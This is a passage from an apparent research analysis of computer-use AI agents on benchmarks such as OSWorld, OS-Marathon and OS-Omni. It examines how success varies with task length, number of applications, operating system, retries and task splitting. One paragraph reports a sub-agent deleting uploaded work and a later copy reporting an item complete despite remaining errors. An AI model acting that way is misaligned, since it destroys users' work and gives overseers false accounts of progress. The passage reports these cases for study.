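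Step limits can change the slope more for some models than for others. On OSWorld-Verified, agents need about 30 steps on average and had up to 100. On OSWorld 2.0, they had up to 500, and Opus 4.7 used an average of 318 when taking one action at a time, so the limit was tighter relative to the work. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, which includes lower limits, Opus 4.7 completed 4.6% of tasks within 150 steps, 13% within 300 and 13.9% within 500. Its slope would therefore be 0.82 at the lowest limit and 0.61 at the highest. GPT-5.5, which batches its actions, completed 13% at all three limits.

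Batching lets a model take several actions in one step, so it can do far more work before reaching a step limit. Opus 4.8 averaged about 190 actions per task with single actions and 482 actions in 103 steps with batching, at about the same cost of $70–80 per task. A model that uses its steps more efficiently may therefore show a smaller drop in success as tasks get longer, without making fewer mistakes per action.

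Scores also depend on reasoning effort. In Snorkel AI's results, Opus 5 scored 19–22% at low effort and 31–44% at maximum effort, while Opus 4.8 needed maximum effort to reach 20.6%. Yutori's copy of the official short-benchmark results doesn't list an effort setting. If Opus 5 used less effort on the short benchmark than on the long tasks, its short score is too low for this comparison and its slope looks too gentle.

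### Long tasks with other difficulties

OSWorld 2.0 differed from the old test in more than its length and its greater use of several applications. XLANG Lab tagged 43 of the 108 tasks as requiring information that neither the instruction nor the screen states directly, and 30 as involving substantial editing of images, video, audio or 3D models. In one booking task, a pop-up keeps moving while the agent decides where to click, so the close button is somewhere else by the time the agent acts.

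Such tasks can defeat an agent even when they are short. Based on average partial scores, XLANG Lab classed 44% of the tasks that should take a skilled person less than half an hour as hard for agents, and only 11% as easy. It concludes that the relation between human time and success on software tasks applies only partly to computer use. These extra difficulties would make the slope between the two benchmarks steeper than length alone would. If newer models are better at reading hidden information or editing video, their slopes would be gentler even if they handled length no better.

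We can use the shortest tasks in OSWorld 2.0 to check whether success drops between the benchmarks by more than task length explains. Starting from the short-benchmark scores, a slope of 0.6 predicts 26% success for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Opus 4.7 on 30-minute tasks. On tasks under 45 minutes, they scored 24% and 20%. Length is enough to explain GPT-5.5's result. Opus 4.7's shortfall could reflect a further drop between the benchmarks, but it could also be chance, because this band has only 25 tasks.

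## Success by number of applications

An agent working across several applications has to remember what it found in one window while it acts in another, and it has to handle each program's own menus and conventions. Tasks that need more applications also tend to be longer, so a low score on them doesn't show whether the length or the number of applications caused the failures. This complicates comparisons between the two versions of OSWorld, because about 65% of tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* need at least two applications or web services, compared with 27% in the original.

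### More applications at the same length

*WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two difficulties. A language model generated tasks for 17 Windows programs, based on the daily work of 16 occupations, and people filtered the results. Some tasks use one application, while others use several in a fixed sequence, such as cropping an image to a square in Paint and emailing it from Thunderbird. The hardest add conditions or calculations, such as working out a quarter's growth rate from a spreadsheet, entering it in a report and emailing the report.

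The table shows how many tasks each agent completed. The percentages imply 39, 80 and 50 tasks in the three groups. The last column compares one-application tasks with all the others.

| Agent | One application | Several, in sequence | Several, with reasoning | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with accessibility tree | 35.9% | 17.5% | 14.0% | 1.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, screenshots only | 38.5% | 15.0% | 8.0% | 1.49 |
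| Gemini 3 Pro, screenshots only | 25.6% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 2.15 |
| Agent S3 with Gemini 3 Flash | 30.8% | 16.3% | 10.0% | 1.02 |
| Agent S3 with Qwen3-VL-Plus | 17.9% | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.93 |
| GPT-5.2, screenshots only | 5.1% | 1.3% | 0.0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, screenshots only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

All these models date from late 2025, so the results can't show a change between generations. Some of the scores reflect the set-up more than the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed every task in the table, although it scored 62.9% on the reissued OSWorld. Li and colleagues attribute the very low Claude and GPT scores to trouble locating things on the screen.

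The step limits were also tight. Agents had 15 steps for one-application tasks, which need at least 9.7 expert actions on average, and 25 steps for multi-application tasks, which need at least 18.1. The limits therefore exceeded the minimum by about 55% for one application and 38% for several, and this difference alone could lower the scores on multi-application tasks.

To control for length, Li and colleagues compared a subset of single-application and multi-application tasks that need about 11 actions. Success fell from 46.2% with one application to 14.3% with several, and the average share of checkpoints passed fell from 65.7% to 35.1%. This suggests that using several applications makes tasks harder, even at similar length. The estimate is imprecise because the subset includes only some of the 39 single-application tasks. If it includes 13, the smallest number consistent with 46.2%, the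 margin of error on that figure is about 27 percentage points either way.

This result suggests that most of the gap between the two OSWorld benchmarks has causes other than the number of applications. The fall from 46.2% to 14.3% is 1.6 in log-odds, and the share of multi-application tasks is 37 percentage points higher in OSWorld 2.0. Multiplying these gives a fall of about 0.6, whereas Claude Opus 4.8's log-odds of success fall by about 3 in total between the benchmarks. This estimate assumes that one small comparison on Windows would also hold for much longer tasks on Ubuntu.

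Li and colleagues also recorded the first checkpoint that each multi-application run missed. With screenshots alone, Gemini 3 Flash missed the first checkpoint in 23% of runs, the second in 34% of the runs still on track, and the third in 42% of the runs that remained. We would expect the failure rate to rise like this if moving information between programs is the hard part, but later checkpoints may also be harder for other reasons.

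### From two applications to four

*OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) compares older and newer agents on the same tasks, so it can show whether newer agents' success falls less as applications are added. Each of its 100 tasks repeats one job over a set of files, such as entering receipts in an expense report, marking exam papers or filling in an insurance claim from several documents. The tasks take a person roughly 50 to 200 steps.

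Wu and colleagues report two success rates by number of applications. The field-level rate is the share of entries, such as a date or an amount, that the agent gets right. The subtask-level rate is the share of items, such as receipts, for which the agent gets every entry right.

| Field-level success | 2 applications | 3 applications | 4 applications | Fall in log-odds, 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
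| Agent S2.5 with GPT-5 | 50.5% | 26.9% | 11.1% | 2.10 |
| UiPath with Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.0% | 37.3% | 18.0% | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.4 with native computer use | 79.8% | 65.0% | 52.5% | 1.27 |
| People | 93.6% | 87.4% | 83.7% | 1.05 |

| Subtask-level success | 2 applications | 3 applications | 4 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2.5 with GPT-5 | 39.9% | 15.4% | 0.0% |
| UiPath with Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.5% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
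| GPT-5.4 with native computer use | 69.0% | 34.7% | 31.6% |
| People | 82.6% | 79.9% | 76.5% |

On these figures, GPT-5.4's success falls less than that of the older GPT-5 as applications are added. Between two and four applications, GPT-5.4's field-level success rate dropped by 27 percentage points, compared with 39 for Agent S2.5. The drop in log-odds was also smaller, at 1.27 compared with 2.10. On four-application tasks, GPT-5.4 got nearly a third of the subtasks entirely right, while Agent S2.5 got none entirely right.

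The evidence is weaker on the ln(−ln success) scale, where the field-level changes are similar, at 1.05 for GPT-5.4 and 1.17 for Agent S2.5. The two agents' success rates don't overlap, and GPT-5.4 does about as well with four applications as Agent S2.5 does with two, so the difference could also be the same curve shifted toward more applications.

The subtask results are also mixed. From two applications to three, log-odds fell slightly more for GPT-5.4, the newer agent, than for Agent S2.5 (1.43 versus 1.29). GPT-5.4 declined less only when a fourth application was added, where Agent S2.5 scored zero.

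The other agents don't show a clear trend by generation either. UiPath with Opus 4.5 had almost the same overall field-level score as Agent S2.5 (31.9% and 33.5%), but a much smaller decline. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored far lower than either and fell by 1.19, about as much as GPT-5.4. The still smaller GPT-5.4 nano fell by 2.2, although it started from a success rate of only 3.0%. Agent S2.5 is therefore the only one of the three stronger agents with a steep decline, which is too little evidence to draw a conclusion about its generation.

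The scaffolds also differ. Agent S2.5 is a framework that divides planning and screen control between components, while GPT-5.4 used its built-in computer-use ability with high reasoning effort. A fair comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 would run both on the same scaffold.

Wu and colleagues report Agent S2.5 with GPT-5 twice, once among the baselines and once as the starting point for a later experiment, which gives some idea of the noise. Its subtask score on business tasks was 30.6% in one case and 40.0% in the other, so differences of ten points in a single category may mean little. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Agent S2.5 on four-application tasks is much larger than that.

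### Different applications, different work

The number of applications in OS-Marathon is closely tied to the kind of work. GPT-5.4 nano, for example, completed subtasks only in note-taking tasks with two applications. Wu and colleagues find education and insurance hardest across agents, and attribute this to the need to check several sources against each other. Insurance claims, for instance, require both the policy and the supporting documents.

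Success also depends on the type of program. Most mistakes in a web form can be undone, but an accidental drag or a paste into the wrong cell can ruin a spreadsheet.

| Field-level success | Web forms | Spreadsheets | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2.5 with GPT-5 | 50.6% | 5.3% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 with native computer use | 77.3% | 59.8% | 0.8 |

GPT-5.4 closed much more of the gap between web forms and spreadsheets than of the gap between two applications and four. If the four-application tasks use spreadsheets more, most of its apparent flattening could come from learning to handle them. In the education tasks, where agents mark exam papers and enter the results, Agent S2.5 got 2.7% of fields right and GPT-5.4 got 57.8%. This suggests that Agent S2.5 could hardly do this work, however many applications it involved.

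Task length explains less of the field-level decline. Wu and colleagues also split the tasks into those that people completed within 100 steps and those that took them between 100 and 200. GPT-5.4's field-level rate fell only from 70.1% in the shorter group to 66.5% in the longer one, and Agent S2.5's fell from 36.1% to 30.4%. We would expect this if accuracy on each entry depends mostly on the kind of entry, since adding more receipts to a task does not make each one harder to read.

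GPT-5.4 fully completed 16.2% of the shorter tasks and 6.8% of the longer ones, while Agent S2.5 fully completed 5.6% of the shorter tasks and none of the longer ones. Overall, GPT-5.4 completed 11.5% of tasks, Agent S2.5 2.8% and UiPath's agent 0.6%, compared with 82.6% for people.

Wu and colleagues do not break whole-task completion down by number of applications, and the subtask rates are a poor substitute. Suppose a task consists of five receipts, and the agent's results on them are independent. GPT-5.4 would get all five right 16% of the time at its subtask rate for two applications, and 0.3% of the time at its rate for four. The results aren't actually independent, because one entry in the wrong place can displace the next, but the example shows how a moderate decline in subtask success can leave very few tasks completed.

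### What OSWorld's overall scores imply

OSWorld results cover a longer period, from 2024 to 2026, and 101 of the benchmark's 369 tasks use several applications. Xie and colleagues publish the recorded runs behind the official results on the reissued tasks, so analysts could compare multi-application tasks with the rest across several generations of agents. The overall scores can't replace that comparison, but they do place useful limits on what it could find.

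The best model in 2024 solved 12.24% of tasks, or about 45. Even if all 45 had used several applications, it would have solved only 45% of the multi-application tasks. The highest score in August 2026, from Intelligence-Indeed Agent, was 90.2%, or about 326 of the 361 tasks that most testers run. Even if every task it failed used several applications, it solved at least 62% of the multi-application tasks, whichever group the eight omitted Google Drive tasks belong to.

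Success on multi-application tasks has therefore risen, so progress on OSWorld was not limited to one-application tasks. The repairs to the benchmark make the two scores less comparable, but they are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

These limits do not show whether the gap between the two groups has narrowed. The 2026 agent could have solved every one-application task and about 62% of the multi-application tasks, or every multi-application task and about 87% of the one-application tasks. Pillai and colleagues report that frontier agents exceeded 85% overall by July 2026. That figure leaves a wider range of possibilities, since an agent at exactly 85% might have solved as few as 42% of the multi-application tasks.

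Even a direct comparison using the recorded runs would have limited precision. If we compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 (62.9%) with Claude Opus 5 (83.4%), the change in the gap between one-application and multi-application tasks would have a standard error of about 0.4 in log-odds. The gap would have to shrink by about 0.8, roughly the difference between Agent S2.5 and GPT-5.4 on OS-Marathon, before we could be reasonably sure the change was real.

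### A desktop and a phone

An agent may also have to move between devices. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 12 workflows that combine an Ubuntu or Windows desktop with an Android phone, which appears in a window on the desktop. The agent edits or creates a file on the phone, moves it to the desktop, uses it to produce a document or spreadsheet in LibreOffice, and sends results back to the phone. Its other 288 tasks are split equally among six platforms.

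| | Linux | Windows | Android | Web | macOS | iOS | Desktop and phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.6% | 78.4% | 72.6% | 76.9% | 79.8% | 75.2% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.4% | 62.5% | 81.3% | 70.8% | 54.2% | 41.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6% | 66.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.8% | 58.3% | 66.7% | 81.3% | 39.6% | 18.8% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62.5% | 22.9% | 41.7% | 22.9% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 33.3% |
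| Qwen 3.8 Max | 6.3% | 6.3% | 31.3% | 6.3% | 4.2% | 12.5% | 25.0% |

Opus 5.5 matches people on the 12 workflows that combine a desktop and a phone, and leads GPT-6 Astra by 25 points. That lead amounts to only three workflows, and Shen and colleagues advise caution about these differences.

To see whether combining devices adds difficulty, we can compare each model's score on the combined workflows with its average on the separate platforms. If the phone counts for half and Linux and Windows for a quarter each, that average is about 78% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 72% for Gemini 4 Argon. Opus 5.5 scored slightly above its average on the combined workflows, while the other two scored about 20 points below theirs. A model whose true success rate equaled its average would score that low by chance about one time in ten.

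The weaker models also do not consistently do worse on tasks that use two devices. Qwen 3.8 Max completed 25% of the combined workflows but only 6.3% of the Linux tasks and 6.3% of the Windows tasks. The workflows probably also differ from the other tasks in content. Shen and colleagues describe tasks that span several applications as harder than single-application tasks, but they do not report separate success rates for the 53 multi-application tasks. All the models they tested are from 2026, so their results provide little evidence about change between generations.

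The comparison between operating systems uses more tasks, 48 for each platform. Opus 5.5 completed 41 tasks on Linux and 20 on iOS, a difference far too large to be due to chance. People succeeded about 75% of the time on both systems and took an average of around three and a half minutes per task on each, so the iOS tasks were not harder for people or much longer. One possible reason for the gap is that developers have had years to improve their agents on Ubuntu, which OSWorld uses.

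Opus 5.5's log-odds of success were 2.1 lower on iOS than on Linux, a drop as large as Agent S2.5's between two and four applications on OS-Marathon. Gemini 4 Argon's were 4.6 lower. An agent's results on tasks of similar length can therefore vary greatly with the operating system, even when people find the tasks about equally difficult.

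## Experiments that separate step errors, recovery and inability

An agent that does worse on iOS than on Linux may make more mistakes on iOS, repair fewer of them, or not know how to do some of the tasks. Likewise, a newer agent may beat an older one on long tasks because it makes fewer mistakes, repairs more of them, or can do tasks the older one couldn't. As the recovery formula showed, final success rates can't distinguish fewer mistakes from better repair. They also don't show whether the improvement comes from tasks the older agent could already do or from tasks it couldn't.

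Newly solvable tasks can make the length–success curve either flatter or steeper, depending on how long those tasks are.

An experimenter can separate the explanations only by keeping the task fixed and changing something else. Repeating a task shows whether the agent fails by chance. If the experimenter supplies the plan, any remaining failures come from carrying it out. To measure recovery, the experimenter has to put an error into a run, or tell the agent about one it has made, and watch what it does next.

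### Running the same tasks again

Suppose an agent solves half the tasks in a set. If it has an even chance on every task, it will solve about a quarter of them twice in a row. If it can always do half the tasks and never the other half, it will solve the same half both times. An agent that makes random errors on a task will therefore solve it on some runs and fail on others, while an agent that is unable to do the task will fail on every run.

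Both patterns appear on OSWorld. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) reports ten runs of each task by GPT-5 on the Agent S3 scaffold. The agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once but only about 36% every time, so it solved about 42% on only some runs and never solved about 22%. If every task had had the same 58% chance of success, the agent's average in a set of three runs, it would have solved only 0.4% of tasks all ten times and failed almost none all ten times.

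Task length alone can't produce this split, since only about 12% of OSWorld's tasks need more than 20 actions. Suppose the agent had an error rate of about 7% per action, which would give it a 20% chance of completing a 21-action task. It would complete a task of the median length, six actions, 63% of the time and would almost never do so ten times in a row. Some tasks must therefore be much harder per step than others, and this mixture can make a hazard rate appear to fall with length.

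The 22% probably overstates the share of tasks that GPT-5 was unable to do. An agent with a 10% chance of completing a task fails it ten times in a row about a third of the time, and some of OSWorld's tasks are faulty. Even at face value, the 22% accounts for only about half the failures in a typical run, since a single run failed about 42% of the tasks. The remaining failures were on tasks that the agent could sometimes do.

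Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also ran six agents three times each. The third column below shows how often all three runs would have succeeded if every task had been equally hard for the agent. The last column shows how often the other two runs also succeeded when one run did.

| Agent | One run | All three runs | All three, if tasks were equally hard | Other two also succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
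| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 35% | 87% |
| GPT-5 with Agent S3 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19% | 79% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13% | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with Agent S3 | 32.9% | 22.2% | 4% | 67% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% | 15.2% | 2% | 60% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 12.5% | 1% | 55% |

Each agent's results depend heavily on the task, but no agent is fully consistent across runs. Three runs are too few to tell how many tasks an agent can't do. Sonnet 4.6, for example, could have failed all three runs on anywhere from 12% to 25% of the tasks.

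The agents come from different developers and vary greatly in size, so the table can't show what changes between generations. To see that, we would need many runs of two releases from one family on the same scaffold. If the newer release made fewer random errors, it would always solve tasks that the older one solved only sometimes. If it had gained new abilities, fewer tasks would fail every time. Sorting the tasks by length would then show which of these changes had affected the success rate on long tasks.

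"Random" here covers variation in the computer as well as in the model's output. The researchers removed the randomness from three of the smaller models' choice of words, so that the same input always produced the same output. OpenCUA's single-run success rate rose to 25.9%, but it still succeeded on all three runs for only 18.0% of tasks, presumably because the computer's timing and responses varied. In another test, the researchers changed the wallpaper, cursor size, icons, time zone and dock position, none of which affects how the programs work. The share of tasks that Sonnet 4.6 solved on all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.

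### Telling an agent that it has failed

A task can also fail repeatedly because the agent's interpretation of the instruction differs from what the scoring script checks. When asked to make Times New Roman "the default Font", GPT-5 changed the default in the open document, but the script checked the setting for all future documents. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had a language model rewrite the OSWorld instructions to state what the script would check, and corrected 25 of the 361 by hand. GPT-5's success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, Kimi K2.5's from 50.8% to 55.5%, and Sonnet 4.6's from 70.2% to 73.1%. Some OSWorld failures that look like inability therefore come from reasonable guesses about unclear instructions.

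The same researchers ran an experiment that comes close to testing repair. When an attempt at the original task failed, they told the agent so and let it try again, up to five times. In one version, they told it only that the task was not complete. In the other, a simulated user also explained what was wrong, but not how to fix it.

| Agent | No retries | Told only that it failed | Told what was wrong |
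|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with Agent S3 | 57.6% | 64.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.2% | 77.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 62.3% | 72.7% |

With the bare message, the agent doesn't have to notice that something is wrong, which is the first part of recovery, but it still has to find and fix the mistake. Given five chances to do so, GPT-5 eliminated about a sixth of its failures and Sonnet 4.6 about a tenth. With an explanation, GPT-5 eliminated about a third and Sonnet 4.6 about a quarter, although some of that gain comes from clearing up ambiguous instructions.

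GPT-5 solved 64.5% of tasks with one attempt and five retries, fewer than expected from six separate runs. It solved about 78% at least once in ten separate runs, and each extra run adds less than the one before, so six should have solved at least 69%. In the researchers' example runs, the agent resumed from the computer as its failed attempt had left it, with that attempt still in its history. Starting again from scratch may therefore be easier for GPT-5 than repairing its own work. The comparison assumes that the ten runs used the same set-up as the retries, and a step limit shared between attempts could also explain the shortfall.

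If agents generally have this difficulty, it would hurt them most on long tasks, where starting again means repeating more work. All three models gained from retries, but each comes from a different developer, so the differences between them are weak evidence about whether newer models repair more errors.

### When the model already has the plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tried to remove inability altogether. They first rearranged the simple formula for errors that build up. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, the longest task it can complete with probability s has about

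H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. With s at 50%, raising p from 99% to 99.9% lengthens H from 69 steps to 693, although a test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point.

Their experiment used only text, with no screen or mouse. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn it received one word and had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. The model didn't need a plan or knowledge of its own. The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without writing out their reasoning.

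All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. A model with a steady accuracy of 99% per turn would have had about a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without one, so the error rate must have risen in later turns. Carrying forward a wrong total can't explain the rise, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had.

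To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' histories so that earlier answers were either all correct or wrong in a chosen share of cases. At turn 100, accuracy was below its starting level even when the history had no errors, so the length of the history lowered accuracy somewhat on its own. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this effect self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it. In Noorain and colleagues' rescored chains of tool calls, an earlier error also lowered later accuracy.

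These two effects change the length–success curve differently. Errors caused by a long history can end a run that has been error-free so far, so they raise the hazard on long tasks. Self-conditioning begins only after a mistake. If the agent never repairs that mistake, the task has already failed under binary completion, and further mistakes don't change the result. Self-conditioning therefore affects success only when the agent could still have recovered, because it adds new errors before the agent has repaired the old one.

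Reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer, were not affected by earlier mistakes in their history. They could also do far more additions in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four when it answered directly, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed over 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Most computer-use agents in 2024 ran on models without this kind of reasoning, so reasoning may have made recovery easier for later agents. But a mistake on a computer can also leave a wrong file or a changed setting, which can mislead even a model that is unaffected by the mistakes in its history.

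Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave agents plans for OSWorld tasks. A language model compared several runs of a task, labelled as successes or failures, and wrote a plan for the next runs. With the clarified instructions and two rounds of these plans, GPT-5's success rate rose from 68.1% to 72.5%, and the share of tasks it solved on all three runs rose from 57.6% to 65.1%. Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 73%. The researchers suspect its plans were poor, because Sonnet 4.6 often worked by running code, and the model comparing the runs had trouble detecting what the code had changed. Another possibility is that choosing an approach was no longer Sonnet 4.6's main difficulty.

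### Seeing what an action changed

An agent can't repair a mistake it doesn't notice, and it often has only screenshots to go by. Pillai and colleagues built Desktop-Delta Bench to test how well models understand the change from one screen to the next in recordings of people doing office work on Ubuntu. Its 2,013 items, all checked by people, require the model only to interpret the images.

In 463 of the items, the model puts three screenshots in chronological order. In 105 of these, one screenshot is a decoy from a different recording, and the model has to identify it and order the other two. Random guessing would be right about 8% of the time. Of the eight models tested in July 2026, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored highest, with 65.1% on items without a decoy and 65.7% on items with one. Claude Opus 4.8 identified up to 97.1% of the decoys, but in the same test it got both parts right in only 51.4%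 of cases, so its ordering of the remaining pair was little better than chance once it had found the decoy.

The other 1,550 items show the screen before and after one action, and the model has to say what the action was. Each kind of action was scored from 0 to 1, with penalties for both missed and mistaken identifications. The best scores were 0.96 for clicks, 0.95 for typed text, about 0.75 for drags and 0.66 for keyboard commands. No model named the exact keys for more than 46.4% of the keyboard commands. A keyboard command such as saving a file may change a single character in the window's title bar. A failed save is therefore easy to overlook, and its consequences may appear much later in the task.

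Agents know which action they have just attempted, an advantage the models in this test lacked. The ordering items also skip many actions, sometimes minutes of work. The scores therefore don't measure how often errors go unnoticed during real tasks.

They also don't track scores on short tasks closely. Claude Sonnet 5 and MiniMax M3 both got about 39% of the ordering items right, although Sonnet 5 scored 81.2% on OSWorld-Verified and MiniMax M3 scored 75.2%. Allowing more reasoning made little difference to any model. Opus 4.8 did better at ordering than MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.6 and also completed four times as many OSWorld 2.0 tasks, but this comparison covers only three models and may reflect general ability. The test includes no models from 2024, so we can't tell whether understanding of screen changes has improved faster or slower than task success.

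### More steps and more actions per step

GPT-5.5's completion rate on *OSWORLD 2.0* hardly changed between the lowest step limit and the highest. A higher limit should have helped if the agent was failing long tasks because it ran out of steps to finish or correct itself. With a limit of 500 steps, it used only 95 on average, so at most a fifth of its runs can have reached the limit. GPT-5.5 usually stopped by itself with the task unfinished or wrong, and a higher limit would not have helped in those runs. Its partial score was 49.5%, so on average it earned about half of the available credit.

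Claude Opus 4.7, which took one action at a time and used far more steps, did gain from a higher step limit. The benefit of a higher limit therefore depends partly on how early an agent decides it has finished.

XLANG Lab's comparison of single and batched actions is also relevant to checking, because an agent that batches actions takes several before it looks at the screen again.

| | Binary | Partial | Steps per task | Actions per task |
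|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, single actions | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | 318 |
| Opus 4.7, batched actions | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | 597 |
| Opus 4.8, single actions | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | 191 |
| Opus 4.8, batched actions | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | 482 |

With batching, Opus 4.7 completed four or five more of the 108 tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. Its partial score did not rise, so batching seems to have helped it finish a few more tasks without improving its work overall.

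With batching, Opus 4.7 looked at the screen once every 3.7 actions and Opus 4.8 once every 4.7. Completion didn't fall for either model, though it should have if success depended on checking every click. But both models also took many more actions, which could have made up for any harm from looking less often. A cleaner test of the value of checking would fix the total number of actions and vary only how often the agent looked.

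### Dividing a long task into short ones

If a long history causes errors, an agent should do better when it starts each part of a task with a fresh history. Wu and colleagues tested this on OS-Marathon, whose tasks repeat one job over many files. A separate planning component, the orchestrator, split each task into items such as single receipts and assigned them one at a time to new copies of Agent S2.5 with GPT-5. In another variant, the agent could consult a record of a person doing a few items.

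| Agent S2.5 with GPT-5 | Fields correct | Items entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 33.9% | 25.3% |
| With orchestrator | 29.1% | 16.0% |
| With human demonstration | 51.0% | 41.2% |
| With both | 40.8% | 27.4% |

The orchestrator made the results worse. It could keep the agent working until the last receipt, but that didn't help when the agent couldn't enter a receipt. Only the insurance tasks improved, with the share of correct fields rising from 35.6% to 48.6%, but the share of entirely correct items did not rise.

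Splitting the task also made errors harder to repair. In one run, the first four receipts went in correctly. The copy working on the fifth deleted receipts it had uploaded because it judged them wrong, looked for the file in the wrong folder and gave up. The next copy started with no record of these mistakes, although the form still contained errors and its number fields were already full. The copy took its instruction to mean uploading a receipt, did so, and reported the item complete. The original agent would at least have had a record of the deletion.

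The demonstration's success suggests that much of the unchanged agent's failure came from not knowing the procedure. Liu and colleagues found the same when they let an agent explore GIMP and LibreOffice in advance. The extra knowledge improved the agent's work on each item without changing the number of items.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also divides a task among copies with fresh histories, but adds a check after each part. A manager chooses the next subtask, an executor carries it out, and an auditor inspects the computer but cannot change anything. The manager records work as complete only if the auditor has confirmed it. An error can still damage the computer, but the next executor receives a checked account of what remains.

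Their best-controlled comparison uses WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine screen control with typed commands. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus, running in the Claude Code scaffold, completed 51.8% of them. With the manager and auditor added, the same model and scaffold completed 80.7%. One task required the agent to standardise a document's headings by applying styles in LibreOffice. The original set-up edited the file directly, stopped when the headings looked right and scored zero. The new set-up used LibreOffice, and the auditor confirmed the style of all 15 headings.

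This comparison changes the planning, the history and the checking together, so it doesn't show how much the checking contributed. The system also used 2.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), but more computation can't be the whole explanation. On 17 WeaveBench tasks involving games, the same additions raised Opus 4.7's average score from 0.68 to 0.81 while reducing its token use by a third.

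The results on OSWorld 2.0 are less certain. Qwen 3.7-Plus went from 2.8% to 8.3%, or from three completed tasks to nine. But Ma and colleagues took the lower figure from XLANG Lab's published results, in which the model took single actions with reasoning switched off, while their own system could also use typed commands. On a subset of 34 tasks, Opus 4.7 went from seven completed to twelve, a difference that chance could explain. (The paper's abstract gives slightly lower percentages, which fit 35 tasks.)

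The game tasks also show how easily we can mistake a failed run for inability. Qwen 3.7-Plus scored 0.04 or less on six of the 17 tasks in the original set-up, but between 0.30 and 0.92 on the same six with the manager and auditor. Some of that improvement would probably have come from running the tasks again, because tasks chosen for their low scores tend to score higher the second time. Repeated runs under both set-ups would show how much.

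## What recorded runs show about errors and repair

A recorded run contains the agent's screenshots, its actions and often its written reasoning, so a reader can see where the agent went wrong and sometimes whether it noticed. In analyses of runs by agents from 2024 to 2026, the most prominent errors shift from clicking in the wrong place to losing information and failing to check results. But the tasks and the definitions of an error also changed, so the agents may have changed less than these analyses suggest.

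### Misclicks in 2024

In its comparison of domains, METR wrote that 75% of failed examples on OSWorld were "due to mouse click inaccuracies". The OSWorld paper makes a weaker claim in the sentence that METR quotes in a footnote. It reports that inaccurate clicks were the most common error, found in more than 75% of 550 failed runs from several experimental settings. A run that contains a misclick may still have failed for another reason. The sentence also gives no breakdown by model, although the experiments included models as different as GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and the much weaker CogAgent.

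The same experiments roughly test how many failures the misclicks caused. In one setting, software drew numbered boxes around the buttons and fields on the screen, and the model named a box instead of giving coordinates. If misclicks alone had caused three quarters of GPT-4V's failures, removing them would have raised its success rate from 5% to about 76%. With the boxes, its success rate was 11.77%. GPT-4o did slightly worse with the boxes (4.59%) than without them (5.03%). The test is imperfect because the boxes clutter dense screens such as spreadsheets, but most of the runs with misclicks would probably have failed even without them.

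OSWorld also reports that agents described detailed and accurate steps in their code comments before clicking in the wrong place, and it takes this as a sign of "strong planning but weak execution capabilities". However, a plan is hard to judge if the agent never carries it out. These runs were limited to 15 steps, and some agents couldn't get past the first menu, so the runs couldn't test whether an agent would forget a figure it had read forty steps earlier. Misclicks may therefore have hidden weaknesses that became visible only once agents could click accurately.

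### From misclicks to lost information

Some of those weaknesses also appear in the next generation of agents. For *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected tasks from about a thousand users and had two anonymous agents attempt each one side by side. The 12 agents ranged from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Misclicks and poor plans were still common. On repetitive jobs such as converting many files, agents also lost track of important information after many steps, and even Claude Sonnet 4 often forgot intermediate goals. When an instruction left out a detail such as a file's location, many agents guessed instead of asking. Others understood the task but appended text where they should have replaced it. The researchers give no counts for these errors, so we can't tell which caused the most failures.

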